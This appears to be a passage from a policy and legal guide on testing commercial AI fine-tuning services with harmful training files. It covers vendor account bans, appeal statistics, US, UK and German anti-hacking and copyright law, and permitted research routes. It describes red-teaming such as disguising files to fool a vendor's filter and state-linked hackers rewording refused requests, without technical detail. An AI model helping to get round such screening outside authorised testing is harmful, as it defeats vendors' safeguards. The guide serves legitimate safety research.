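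The closest recent case is that of a security researcher known as log4j. According to CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026), a Vietnamese report, OpenAI deactivated the account on October 23, 2026, about two days after log4j posted about taking full control of their own Samsung television. The deactivation email cited "Cyber Abuse" and included an appeal button. log4j said they had used OpenAI's tools only to take software apart on their own machine, never to look for vulnerabilities. OpenAI has not confirmed which activity it objected to. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports that Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, said users should not be banned simply for reverse-engineering devices and called the blocks largely accidental.

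Suspensions of ordinary customers also show how little a suspended user may learn. In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude shut down firm without explanation, claims CTO, and issues warning*, Anthropic cited policy violations without naming the term that Belo had broken. It later restored access, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) attributes the suspension to a false positive, probably from an automated system. The same month, according to Mint's *Anthropic blocks OpenClaw's founder from accessing Claude AI, reverses decision in hours*, Anthropic suspended Peter Steinberger, the creator of the AI agent platform OpenClaw, citing "suspicious signals", and reinstated him within hours. Public attention may have helped to end both suspensions quickly,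 so a doctoral student with few followers can't count on the same speed.

### The costs

The direct losses in these cases are modest. Southen lost nearly $300, and log4j reported losing about $500. Prepaid credit is also at risk. In *Help! Banned (API + everything) > OpenAI Recognized Their Error*, a customer says they were still locked out of prepaid credit and more than two years of work even after OpenAI admitted its mistake.

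Suspended customers may also keep receiving bills. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, alpinisme, an employee of an agricultural technology company, wrote that Anthropic had suspended all of the firm's roughly 70 users. The firm's separately paid API account kept working, and the firm received a renewal bill for it, but the administrators could no longer see the account's usage or charges because Anthropic had banned their email addresses.

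For a fine-tuning test, losing access matters much more than losing money. The tuned models stay on the vendor's machines, so a suspended team can't finish testing them or let anyone else check its results. Opening a new account would not help at OpenAI, whose fine-tuning service is closed to new users. Longpre and colleagues report that replacing an account is difficult in any case, because companies also block credit cards and email addresses. A suspension of a few weeks in December would end the university team's experiment at OpenAI even if its appeal succeeded, because the company's cut-off for training jobs is in January.

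### Does the fear of suspension deter research?

Longpre and colleagues argue that it does. In informal discussions for their paper, they heard that many researchers wait to see what others get away with, then copy them. Some may choose milder problems, such as testing text when images would be more provocative. In fine-tuning research, this would mean more studies of harmless data that weakens a model and fewer studies of whether screening catches the most dangerous files.

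The evidence is thin. Longpre and colleagues don't report how many people they spoke to or how many had changed their plans. As they acknowledge, everyone in the sample had chosen to do safety research, so they missed people whom the risk had put off entirely, which would make the problem look smaller than it is. But they also argue for protections that would benefit them, and people who support such a proposal may remember the obstacles better than the projects that went smoothly.

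It is also hard to tell from researchers' choice of models whether the risk of suspension deters them. Longpre and colleagues found that much of the work concentrated on OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama models. Researchers can run Llama models on their own machines, without an account that a vendor could suspend, but they can also inspect the models' internals, which would attract them even if no vendor ever suspended anyone. Several teams, including Qi and colleagues, published attacks on commercial fine-tuning services in 2023, so the risk did not deter everyone.

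More recent evidence consists of a few individual statements. IBTimes UK reported that Matt Brown, a security consultant, described similar restrictions on his own work and said they were encouraging him to invest in hardware and other models. He continued his research but moved it away from the commercial services. If safety researchers do the same, the public will learn more about downloadable models and less about the screening that vendors run on their own servers.

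The evidence makes it likely that the threat of suspension deters some testing, but it gives almost no indication of how much. A better study would survey researchers who considered testing a hosted service, including those who decided against it, and ask what influenced their decision. Cost, ethics approval and the closure of the services could also explain why some decided against testing.

### Why vendors act fast and explain little

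The vendors' best argument is that attackers can easily pose as researchers. In October 2025 OpenAI banned accounts it linked to China and North Korea. Their users had often phrased requests as academic or technical questions, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI bans Chinese, North Korean hacker accounts using ChatGPT to launch surveillance*, and some reworded requests that the model refused. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, describes a banned influence operation that involved a think tank using the names of real researchers. A vendor thus has good reason to distrust an account profile that says the user works at a university.

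Vendors also have to judge patterns. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* that the line between benign and harmful use can be subtle, and that a message may look harmless until it is read alongside others. The university team's graded files would form such a pattern.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) states that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. No safety team could investigate each account by hand and write a personal explanation.

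These arguments support suspending accounts automatically more than they support withholding the reason. Withholding a detailed reason makes sense if it would show an attacker what to change, but vendors already give such reasons when they reject training data. The error message Ayala received from Microsoft was even set up to list the offending lines. It's hard to see why vendors shouldn't also tell suspended customers at least which rule they broke. Vendors that ban many accounts could still treat a small group of verified researchers separately. Sayash Kapoor, one of Longpre's co-authors, told VentureBeat that companies may have good reasons to ban some uses, but he objected to applying the same terms to malicious users and safety researchers.

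### Appeals and mistaken bans

When Longpre and colleagues compared seven companies in 2024, they found evidence of an appeals process at only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Anthropic now has one too. A banned user must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, and Anthropic warns that replies are taking longer than normal. OpenAI accepts appeals through a link in its notice or a web form, and asks for the user and organisation IDs and any relevant context. It promises to respond "as promptly as possible" but sets no deadline.

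Anthropic also publishes figures, which the table shows for each half-year from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. Those for the first half of 2025 come from *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The percentages are calculated from Anthropic's rounded totals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
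| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The success rate of appeals more than tripled in 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have reviewed appeals more generously. The totals don't show which, or how often bans are mistaken, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed in the latest period. Many of the rest may have been spammers with no case, or innocent users who gave up. Anthropic also doesn't separate researchers or business customers from other users in its figures.

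OpenAI has published no comparable figures on bans like log4j's, according to CafeF. PulseAugur's *OpenAI suspends user accounts by mistake* reproduces a post in which OpenAI said that an issue had led it to suspend some accounts incorrectly and that it was restoring them. One person told log4j that OpenAI had reopened their account about 20 minutes after repeated appeals, while another said that OpenAI had rejected their appeal in under an hour with a form letter. In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a paying customer whose work had stopped was still waiting for an answer two days after sending support the recordings it had asked for.

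Appeal procedures exist to correct mistakes, and a vendor that suspends a research team for uploading 40 harmful files has made no mistake about what the team did. The team would have to admit the uploads and ask the vendor to excuse them. Longpre and colleagues noted that outsiders could not tell whether companies ever restored accounts on such grounds, and a technical safe harbor would commit companies to doing so. Until a vendor offers one, the team's best appeal would rest on written permission obtained before the first upload, because the suspension would then be an error.

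## Checking the test against anti-hacking, copyright and criminal law

Uploading data that a vendor forbids does not usually amount to hacking under US federal law, but continuing after the vendor has withdrawn access can. The university team should understand this distinction before it starts, because if the vendor bans the team after 25 of its 60 uploads, it will be tempted to finish from another account.

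### What the CFAA forbids

The CFAA contains several offences. The one most likely to arise concerns people who get information from a computer they had no right to enter. A prosecutor or plaintiff must show that the person:

1. intentionally accessed a computer;
2. did so "without authorization", or exceeded the authorised access they had;
3. obtained information as a result;
4. obtained it from a "protected computer", meaning one used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication.

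In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court noted that the "protected computer" element of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers at least every computer that connects to the internet. A refusal message or a tuned model's answer would count as information. Nearly any dispute about a fine-tuning test would therefore depend on whether the tester's access was authorised.

Penalties range from a fine to ten years in prison. Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can also sue for money or an injunction. Most private plaintiffs qualify by showing a loss of at least $5,000 within one year, and those who qualify this way can recover only economic losses. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, so staff time may be enough. A vendor whose engineers cost it $100 an hour would reach the threshold after 50 hours of investigation.

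*Van Buren* gives defendants an argument against counting investigators' hours as loss. The Supreme Court read the definitions of "damage" and "loss" as focused on technological harms, such as corrupted files, so the team could argue that its uploads caused no such harm. But the Court made this remark while interpreting a different part of the statute, and the definition of "loss" still includes the "cost of responding to an offense."

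The CFAA also makes it an offence to knowingly send a program, information, code or command and so intentionally cause damage without authorisation, even if the sender was authorised to access the system. Damage includes any impairment to the "integrity" of a program or data. A vendor might argue that harmful training impairs the integrity of its model, but fine-tuning leaves the original intact and creates a separate version for the customer, which is the service the vendor sells. The vendor would have a stronger case if the test files crashed its training system or slowed it for other customers, which is a good reason to spread out the uploads.

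### Broken terms

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to search a law enforcement database for a licence plate. He used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and he received 18 months in prison. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three.

The case depended on the CFAA's definition of exceeding authorised access, which is using permitted access to obtain information that a person is "not entitled so to obtain". The government took "so" to include any limit on the circumstances, such as a rule about purpose. The majority thought it referred only to the method already mentioned in the sentence, which is using a computer the person may access. On that reading, an employee violates the CFAA by opening a folder that is closed to them, but not by opening a permitted folder for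 a bad reason. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, because a person either can or cannot enter a system or a part of it.

Congress had also removed a reference to the user's purpose from an earlier version of the law. The majority added that the government's reading would make millions of people criminals for breaking workplace computer rules. The dissenters replied that a right to use someone else's property normally depends on the circumstances, so a person who breaks the owner's conditions is not entitled to what they take.

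Like the police department's rule in Van Buren's case, OpenAI's rule limits the purpose for which access may be used. OpenAI lets the team's account upload files and train models, but not for an unsolicited safety test. The Court also objected to making criminal liability depend on whether an employer words its rule as a limit on "use" or on "access". A vendor would therefore gain little by rewriting its ban as "you may not access the service for safety testing".

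In a footnote, however, the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers can bar access or whether a contract can do so too. A term that barred a class of customers from the whole fine-tuning service would raise that question, but one that admits them and restricts what they do there is much closer to the case the Court decided.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had already considered researchers' position directly in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a challenge brought by Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University. They planned to create fictitious job seekers and job advertisements on recruitment sites to test whether the ranking algorithms discriminated by race or gender, and they knew this would break the sites' terms.

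The court decided that their plans were not crimes under the CFAA. It held that a user acts without authorisation only by getting past an "authentication gate", such as a password check that establishes who has access rights. Agreeing to terms of service is not such a gate. The court thought that long and changeable terms do not give people adequate notice of what is criminal, and that treating them as criminal rules would let each website owner define crimes. It also relied on the principle that judges should read unclear criminal statutes narrowly.

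*Sandvig v. Barr* is of limited help to the team because the decision does not bind other courts and concerns the terms of public, consumer websites. Its reasoning fits better with the standard terms a small team accepts by clicking a button than with an agreement the university's lawyers negotiated. The court also noted that breaking terms may still have civil consequences under other laws.

It also left open whether someone may get through a gate with false or borrowed business information. A team that missed OpenAI's July deadline might be tempted to borrow a login from a company with an active account. The team would then be passing an authentication check improperly, even if the company was happy to help. It would be safer for the company to run the uploads itself with OpenAI's written permission.

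### Access after a ban

The main authority on continuing to use a service after a ban is *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Lawyers usually call it *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's contacts from several social networks. In December 2008 it began using its members' Facebook accounts, with their agreement, to send out a promotion. Facebook demanded in a letter that it stop, then blocked its internet address. Power switched addresses and continued until late January 2009.

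The Ninth Circuit drew two rules from its earlier cases. Breaking a website's terms of use, "without more", cannot create CFAA liability. But a person who accesses a computer without permission, or after the owner has explicitly revoked permission, can be liable, and using technical tricks or a third party's help to gain access does not excuse them. Power therefore did not violate the CFAA before the letter, when it could reasonably think that the members' consent was enough, but it did afterwards.

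Much of the evidence against Power came from its own emails. Its chief executive, Steven Vachani, wrote that the company should prepare for Facebook to try to block it, and other messages discussed how to evade the block. The court also held Vachani personally liable, because the promotion was his idea and he directed it. A professor who told students to continue testing after a ban could face the same argument, whether or not the university was also liable.

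Facebook met the $5,000 threshold with the hours its employees spent investigating and responding. Proskauer's *CFAA Double Feature* (2016), a law firm's article with a later update, reports that the trial court awarded Facebook almost $80,000 under the CFAA, plus a permanent injunction. The award covered only the period after the letter and included the costs of blocking Power and negotiating with it. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the award in 2019.

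The same approach would limit what a vendor could recover from the team. If a vendor spent $3,000 investigating uploads made before a ban and $4,000 investigating uploads made after it, probably only the $4,000 would count, so a claim based on the $5,000 threshold would fail.

The Ninth Circuit did not decide what happens when standard terms automatically revoke permission once a user breaks a rule. It said that getting around an IP address block does not by itself make access unauthorized, since a blocked user may not know about the block or may think a housemate caused it. The court put more weight on Facebook's individual letter to Power, which made clear that Power no longer had permission. An automated email closing a named account probably gives similar notice, but a sudden error message may not.

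Power also broke California's computer crime law, Penal Code section 502. The Ninth Circuit noted that this law requires only knowing access, not unauthorised access, though the person must also take, copy or use data without permission. A vendor in California would probably add this claim to a CFAA suit, and the team could not defend against it just by showing that its login was valid.

In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp* (2022), the Ninth Circuit reached a different result for public data. The analytics company hiQ had copied information from LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view without logging in. LinkedIn revoked its access and tried to block it. According to Proskauer's *Taking Cue from the Supreme Court's Van Buren Decision* (2022), the court found that hiQ had raised at least "serious questions" about whether its copying was lawful under the CFAA, even after the revocation. Mondaq's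 *Narrowing the Scope of the CFAA* quotes the court's reasoning that access is probably not unauthorised when a network generally lets the public see its data.

The court was ruling on a preliminary injunction, so it assessed only the likely answer. As the law firm Farella Braun + Martel explains in *hiQ's Groundbreaking Injunction Against LinkedIn Reaffirmed*, the decision is limited to public information, and sites that require a password may be treated differently. Every fine-tuning service requires an account, so after a ban the ruling would help a team that wanted to keep reading the vendor's public documentation, but not one that wanted to train another model. The ruling also did not protect hiQ from LinkedIn's contract claim. The trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended in December 2022 with an agreed judgment of $500,000 against the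 company.

Commentators disagree about how much *Van Buren* changed the law on letters like Facebook's. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* says it is still unclear whether a letter or a term of service can close a gate without a technical barrier. But it finds less cause for concern than before, and expects courts to read the gate metaphor narrowly. The uncertainty matters little for a suspended fine-tuning account, because the vendor has usually both sent a message and disabled the login.

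### The Justice Department's charging policy

Since May 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. The rule is in the part of its prosecutors' manual headed *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, which the Department of Justice last updated that month. Research qualifies only if the person:

- accesses a computer "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability;
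- works in a manner designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public;
- uses the results primarily to promote the security or safety of that class of devices or online services, or of their users.

The Department of Justice took this definition from a 2021 recommendation by the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. In its announcement, the Department gave the example of someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner, which does not qualify even if the person calls it research.

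Other parts of the policy may protect the team even if its work doesn't meet the definition. Prosecutors cannot charge someone solely for breaking the terms of a web service that the public can join through free or paid registration "without human intervention". For most charges of exceeding authorised access, the computer must be divided into areas by code or configuration, not merely by contract. The Ninth Circuit left open whether a contract can automatically withdraw permission when a user breaks a rule, but the Department rejects that theory.

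The wording about registering without human intervention does not cover some fine-tuning services. Microsoft, for example, controls access to reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, and that service falls outside the wording if a person reviews applications. The more general rules against prosecuting breaches of contract would still apply, but a team that gave false information in its application would find it harder to rely on them.

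The policy offers the team little protection after a ban. If an owner expressly revokes permission, for instance through a clear written demand that the person receives and understands, the Department treats later access as unauthorised. It also warns that a weak barrier is no defence, because technology often permits illegal access. If a vendor bans the team but forgets to disable one of its API keys (the codes that let software connect), the team still lacks permission to use the service.

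Whether AI safety testing counts as research into a "security flaw or vulnerability" is disputable. The university team has a fairly good case, because a filter that lets harmful files through is a failed protective control that attackers could exploit. Measuring whether harmless training makes a model more biased fits less well, since nobody has broken into anything and the bias may be a fairness problem. The reference to the "security or safety" of online services favours a broader reading, but it describes how researchers must use their results, while "security flaw or vulnerability" defines what they must be looking for.

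HPC and Joint Academic Researchers (2024), a group of security policy advocates and academics, told the Copyright Office that good-faith "trustworthiness" research lacked clear legal protection and that the uncertainty was likely to discourage it. They were writing about copyright law, but the Justice Department took its definition from that field, so the same doubt applies to that definition.

Even research that clearly qualifies has only limited protection. The Department could change the policy, and it states that nobody can enforce the policy against it in court. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that the revision does not affect civil liability. A vendor can therefore sue over research that federal prosecutors would decline to charge, unless the vendor has promised not to.

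### The 60 files before and after a ban

Suppose the vendor warns the team after its fifteenth upload and bans it after its twenty-fifth. The table lists risk ratings for a CFAA claim at each stage. No court has considered these exact facts, so the ratings are inferences from the cases above.

| State of the account | What the team does | CFAA risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Uploads harmful files against the terms | Low | The terms limit purpose and content, but the account may use the service |
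| Open | Questions a tuned model that the service released | Low | The vendor gave the account access to it |
| Open | Finds a way to reach a tuned model that the service blocked | High | The vendor has closed that part of the system to the team |
| After a general warning | Continues with the same account | Low, but rising | The vendor has objected without withdrawing permission |
| After a letter closing the fine-tuning service to the team | Starts another training job | High | The vendor has expressly revoked permission for that service |
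| After a ban | Uses a new account, a colleague's login or an old key | High | The Ninth Circuit held Power liable for similar conduct |
| After a ban | Reads public documentation | Low | The reasoning in hiQ covers data open to everyone |
| After a ban | Tests another company's service with a valid account there | Low | The ban does not affect permission from the other company |

The period after a warning is the hardest to judge because warnings differ so much. "Your files violate our policies, and further violations may lead to suspension" leaves the account open, while "Stop all use of the fine-tuning service" withdraws permission to use it. A vendor might also tell the team to stop uploading harmful files but let it continue with other work. That restriction resembles the purpose limit in *Van Buren*, so continuing to upload the files is probably not hacking, but the team would have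 to defend its interpretation against a vendor that had warned it directly. A team that receives any of these warnings should pause and ask the vendor what it still permits.

Disguised files raise a separate problem, because a vendor could argue that a team that fools its filter has broken through a technical barrier. The team would answer that the filter is not an authentication gate, since it checks what a file contains, not who is entitled to enter the system. This answer fits *Sandvig* well, but to accept it a judge would have to treat deliberate deception of a security control as an ordinary breach of contract, and may not be willing to.

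If a vendor requires banned customers to log in to appeal, as Anthropic does, they may still log in, but only for that purpose.

### Accusations and actual cases

In a February 2024 motion in federal court in Manhattan, OpenAI accused The New York Times of paying someone to hack OpenAI's products. The Times had sued the company for copyright infringement and included examples of ChatGPT reproducing passages from the newspaper's articles. OpenAI said that the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get these results and had used deceptive prompts that broke the company's terms. The Times replied that it had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying.

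OpenAI made the accusation as background to a request to dismiss part of the lawsuit and did not bring a CFAA claim, so the court did not have to decide whether the prompts were hacking. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed most of the newspaper's claims to continue. At that stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so he neither accepted nor rejected OpenAI's description. The episode shows that a vendor with a legal interest in discrediting the results may call unwelcome prompting a "hack", but it is little evidence of whether a court would agree.

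There appears to be no public record of a lawsuit or criminal charge against an AI researcher over a good-faith test of a fine-tuning service. This suggests the risk is low for a team that stops when told to. It is weaker evidence about a team that continues after being told to stop, because few researchers may have done so. Threatening letters and settlements also tend to stay private.

The judge in *Sandvig v. Barr* considered the danger real despite the absence of cases. He noted that the government had previously brought similar prosecutions over breached website terms. The head of the Justice Department's computer crime section had also testified that he did not expect a prosecution on comparable facts, but that one was not impossible, even if the harm was trivial. The 2022 policy has since made such a prosecution much less likely.

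### Copyright and section 1201

Under section 1201 of the DMCA, circumvention includes decrypting a work, or avoiding, bypassing or disabling an access control, without the copyright owner's authority. Congress had works such as copy-protected films in mind, but software is also protected by copyright, so security researchers who bypass the lock on a device's software can break this law even if they copy nothing illegally.

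A fine-tuning test might not circumvent an access control. A vendor's data filter screens the files used to train the model but does not control access to the model's code, and a customer whose file passes receives the model's answers but no copy of the software. A login page is closer to an access control. A banned team that opened an account under a false name might therefore face a section 1201 claim as well as a CFAA claim, though it could argue that it used a working password and bypassed nothing.

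A copyright owner can ask for between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving any loss, so the damages are easier to estimate than those for breach of contract. Criminal penalties apply only to people who act wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. Nonprofit educational institutions are exempt from these penalties, but the statute does not clearly exempt their individual staff.

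Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt types of work from the ban, after a public process and a recommendation from the Register of Copyrights. An existing exemption covers good-faith security research on software. It applies to devices the researcher lawfully acquired, or to computer systems whose owner or operator has authorised the research. The vendor is the operator of a hosted fine-tuning service, so the team would still need the vendor's permission.

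During the 2024 cycle, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let researchers circumvent access controls on generative AI platforms to study their biases, and share their findings and methods, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The proposal later covered more than bias. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that supporters wanted to study harmful outputs, including sexually explicit content and material that infringes copyright.

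Opponents argued that the petitioners had not produced the required evidence, including evidence that the research would not infringe copyright. The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption for a different reason. She accepted that the research was important, but found that the obstacles came from companies' control over their own platforms and not from section 1201. An exemption would not, for example, restore an account that a vendor had closed. Levy reports in *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* that Perlmutter concluded an exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns". She suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

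The law requires the Register to consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, and Law360 reports that the agency's recommendation differed from hers. The Library of Congress (2024) followed the Register's recommendation, and its final rule took effect on October 28, 2024 without the exemption.

The refusal does not mean that AI testing breaks section 1201. Perlmutter's reasoning suggests that the section is often irrelevant to such testing, which is mildly reassuring for the university team. But a finding that an exemption would not help does not protect researchers from liability, and a court hearing a vendor's claim could decide differently.

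The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027. In the 2024 cycle, petitions for new exemptions were due in August of the year before the decision, so the equivalent deadline falls in 2026. A team that expects to bypass an access control should check the Copyright Office's list of petitions for a renewed AI proposal, but a proposal gives no legal protection until the Librarian of Congress grants the exemption.

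### Test data that no vendor can authorise

A vendor's permission to test its systems does not make criminal conduct legal. Child sexual abuse material is the clearest example. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess, receive, distribute or produce such images, with no general exception for research. The law can also cover computer-generated images, especially those that look real or show an identifiable child. Text is treated differently, but obscenity law may still apply to it. The team should keep the subject out of both its uploads and its questions to the tuned model, because the model's answers could be illegal material.

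This leaves outsiders unable to test one of the most important safeguards directly. The UK government proposed a partial solution in November 2025, through an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. Ministers would authorise selected AI developers and child protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can generate abuse images, so that they could check models before release without committing an offence. A university would not qualify just by doing similar research. A British team should check which parts of the law are in force and who holds an authorisation, and should not assume that an authorisation protects uploads to a company in another country.

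Controlled technical information is easier to include by accident. US export rules cover some detailed information about weapons and about civilian technology with military uses. Sending it to a server abroad or releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. The rules make an exception for some data protected by end-to-end encryption, but a fine-tuning service has to read its training examples, so that exception is unlikely to help.

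Information that is lawfully public is generally outside these controls, so the team could build its more severe files from published sources and record where each example came from. It should not ask a weapons specialist to fill in missing steps, because the additions may be controlled even if the rest of the file is public. Most research universities have an export control office that can review the files before upload. The files still need that review if the vendor grants an exception, because only the government can grant an export licence.

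Terrorism and explosives laws depend more on purpose. Under US law it is a crime to teach or distribute instructions for making explosives or weapons of mass destruction with the intent that someone use them for a federal crime of violence, or knowing that the recipient plans to. A team running a closed test of a filter does not have that intent. In Britain, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 covers collecting or possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist, even without a plan to use it. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and the statute lists academic research as an example. A British team should write down its purpose and get its university's approval before collecting such material, because it may need to show both.

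### Anti-hacking law in Britain and Germany

A researcher in Europe may be subject to local criminal law even when the vendor's computers are in the United States. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer with intent to gain access to any program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The basic offence carries up to two years in prison and does not require damage.

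A person's access is unauthorised if they are not entitled to control "access of the kind in question" and lack consent from someone who is. That phrase may make a vendor's terms matter more than they do under the CFAA after *Van Buren*. A vendor could argue that it consented to commercial training but not to safety tests. The team would reply that it had consent to upload files and train models, and that its purpose did not change the kind of access.

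In *DPP v Bignell* (1997), a British case much like Van Buren's, two police officers had obtained vehicle records from the police computer for private reasons, and the court held that they had not committed the offence of unauthorised access. Two years later the House of Lords criticised part of that court's reasoning in a case about an American Express employee who had looked at accounts outside her assigned work. British law therefore gives the team a respectable argument, but a weaker one than the Supreme Court's decision gives a team in the United States.

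The Computer Misuse Act has no specific defence for good-faith research. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that the government was considering one for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. Until Parliament passes such a defence, a British team depends on the vendor's consent and on prosecutors' judgment about whether a prosecution is in the public interest. Unlike the CFAA, the Act does not give vendors a right to sue for damages.

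Germany puts more weight on technical security. Section 202a of its criminal code applies to anyone who, without authority, overcomes special protection to gain access to data not meant for them, and the penalty is up to three years in prison or a fine. The answers of a model that the team trained and the service released are meant for the team, so asking it questions should not be an offence even if the terms forbid the test. Using a stranger's credentials after a ban would be much riskier.

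This fits the European Union's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, which requires member states to punish serious illegal access where someone infringes a security measure. According to its introduction, the directive does not impose criminal liability when the case rests only on a breach of terms of service. Member states may have stricter laws, so a team should check the law in the country where it works.

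German courts can still punish researchers who find and report security flaws. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000. While investigating a fault for a client, he had found a password stored in readable form in a company's software and used it to connect to its database, which exposed other customers' data. He reported the problem, but a higher court upheld the conviction. In November 2024 the Justice Ministry published a draft law to exempt people who access a system to find a security gap and intend to report it, provided the access is necessary for that purpose. The governing coalition collapsed within days, and parliament did not pass the draft before the next election.

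## Choosing a permitted route: access programmes, bug bounties and private copies

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta all pay outsiders to find flaws in their products. Some also give researchers free credits, or relax safeguards for people they have vetted. None of these schemes clearly permits anyone to upload harmful files to a fine-tuning service. A team that wants to run such a test has to negotiate written permission or work with a government institute that tests models by agreement with the vendor. The team could instead train a private copy of a model on its own machines, which is easier to arrange but doesn't test the vendor's screening.

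| Route | What it permits | Who decides | What the team may publish | Does it cover fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written permission | Whatever the document names | The vendor | Whatever the document allows | Yes, if the document says so |
| Researcher access programme | Ordinary use, with free credits | The vendor | Results, subject to the vendor's policies | Not with harmful files |
| Trusted-access scheme | Security work with fewer blocks | The vendor, sometimes with the US government | Depends on the terms | No |
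| Public bug bounty | Looking for listed flaws in listed products | The vendor | Usually the flaw, after a delay | At most for ordinary security flaws |
| Private bug bounty | Trying to defeat safeguards on set questions | The vendor | Very little without consent | No |
| Government institute | Whatever the institute and vendor agree | Both | Whatever they agree | Only if they agree on it |
| Private copy | Lawful training within the model's licence | The team | The team's own results | Yes, but not the hosted service |

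### Written permission

Of the routes to the hosted service, only written permission can be tailored to a team's own test. OpenAI considers exceptions to its usage policy case by case. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) describes a narrower route, open only to researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee. They can ask that employee to start an internal approval process, and if the company agrees, it labels the account.

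Google's policy on forbidden uses of generative AI contains a standing exception for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. Google's 2024 post *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* says this exception lets academics and security researchers report vulnerabilities through feedback buttons. That statement does not extend to uploading harmful training data.

A team asking for permission should specify which protections it wants the vendor to lift. It needs the vendor not to suspend the account when the ordinary screening catches something, but it also needs that screening to stay on, because the team can't measure the screening if the vendor exempts the account from all safeguards.

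A vendor that knows about the test might also check the team's account more carefully than other customers' accounts, which would make its screening look better than it is. The team can reduce this risk by agreeing on a testing window of several weeks without naming the upload dates, and by asking the vendor to confirm in writing that the account will get standard treatment. The paper should still disclose that the vendor knew about the test.

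The number of uploads is also worth negotiating. If a vendor allows 20 harmful files and its screening stops them all, the team can say with 95% confidence only that the screening misses fewer than about 14% of such files. If the vendor allows all 40 and the screening stops them all, that limit falls to about 7%, so a vendor that is confident in its screening has a reason to allow the larger test.

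### Researcher access programmes

OpenAI gives researchers up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for a year on any of its publicly available models. Its suggested topics look promising because they include how people could misuse the API and what kinds of red teaming might help developers. But researchers must still follow the usage policies, and anyone who loses access has to appeal through the help centre. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must be actively affiliated with a university or another research organisation, or belong to a nonprofit that does research.

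OpenAI reviews applications four times a year and expects to deliver credits four to six weeks after each review ends. A team that applies for the December 2026 review will therefore probably receive its credits after the January 6 cut-off for training jobs.

Anthropic usually gives $1,000 as well, and reviews applications on the first Monday of each month. It sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week and doesn't explain rejections. Participants get no exemption from the usage policy for red teaming, and staff will act if an organisation's prompts reach the company's thresholds for violations. The programme also excludes fine-tuning. Anthropic does not offer fine-tuning through its own API, and the credits do not cover the preview on Amazon's Bedrock platform.

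Cost rarely prevents a fine-tuning test. At the price Qi and colleagues paid in 2023, 60 training jobs of ten examples each would have cost less than $12, not including queries to the tuned models.

Other research schemes have similar limits. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited researchers to try its next models before release. Its *Early Access Terms* (2024) barred participants from using outputs to train a model and allowed OpenAI to withdraw access without notice. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* describes a fellowship that offers a stipend, mentoring and API credits, but no access to internal systems.

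The cloud company Nebius offered selected researchers early access to its training interface through its *Reinforcement fine-tuning research program*, before a public release planned for the first quarter of 2026. In return, it required feedback to help improve the product. It sought teams in fields such as law, finance and software engineering. A vendor could run a similar programme for people who want to test its safeguards.

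### Trusted access for security work

Trusted-access schemes let approved people use a model for work that its safeguards would normally block. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a pilot based on identity and trust. Users in the pilot must still follow the usage policies, and OpenAI says the scheme should continue to prevent "destructive or unauthorized testing".

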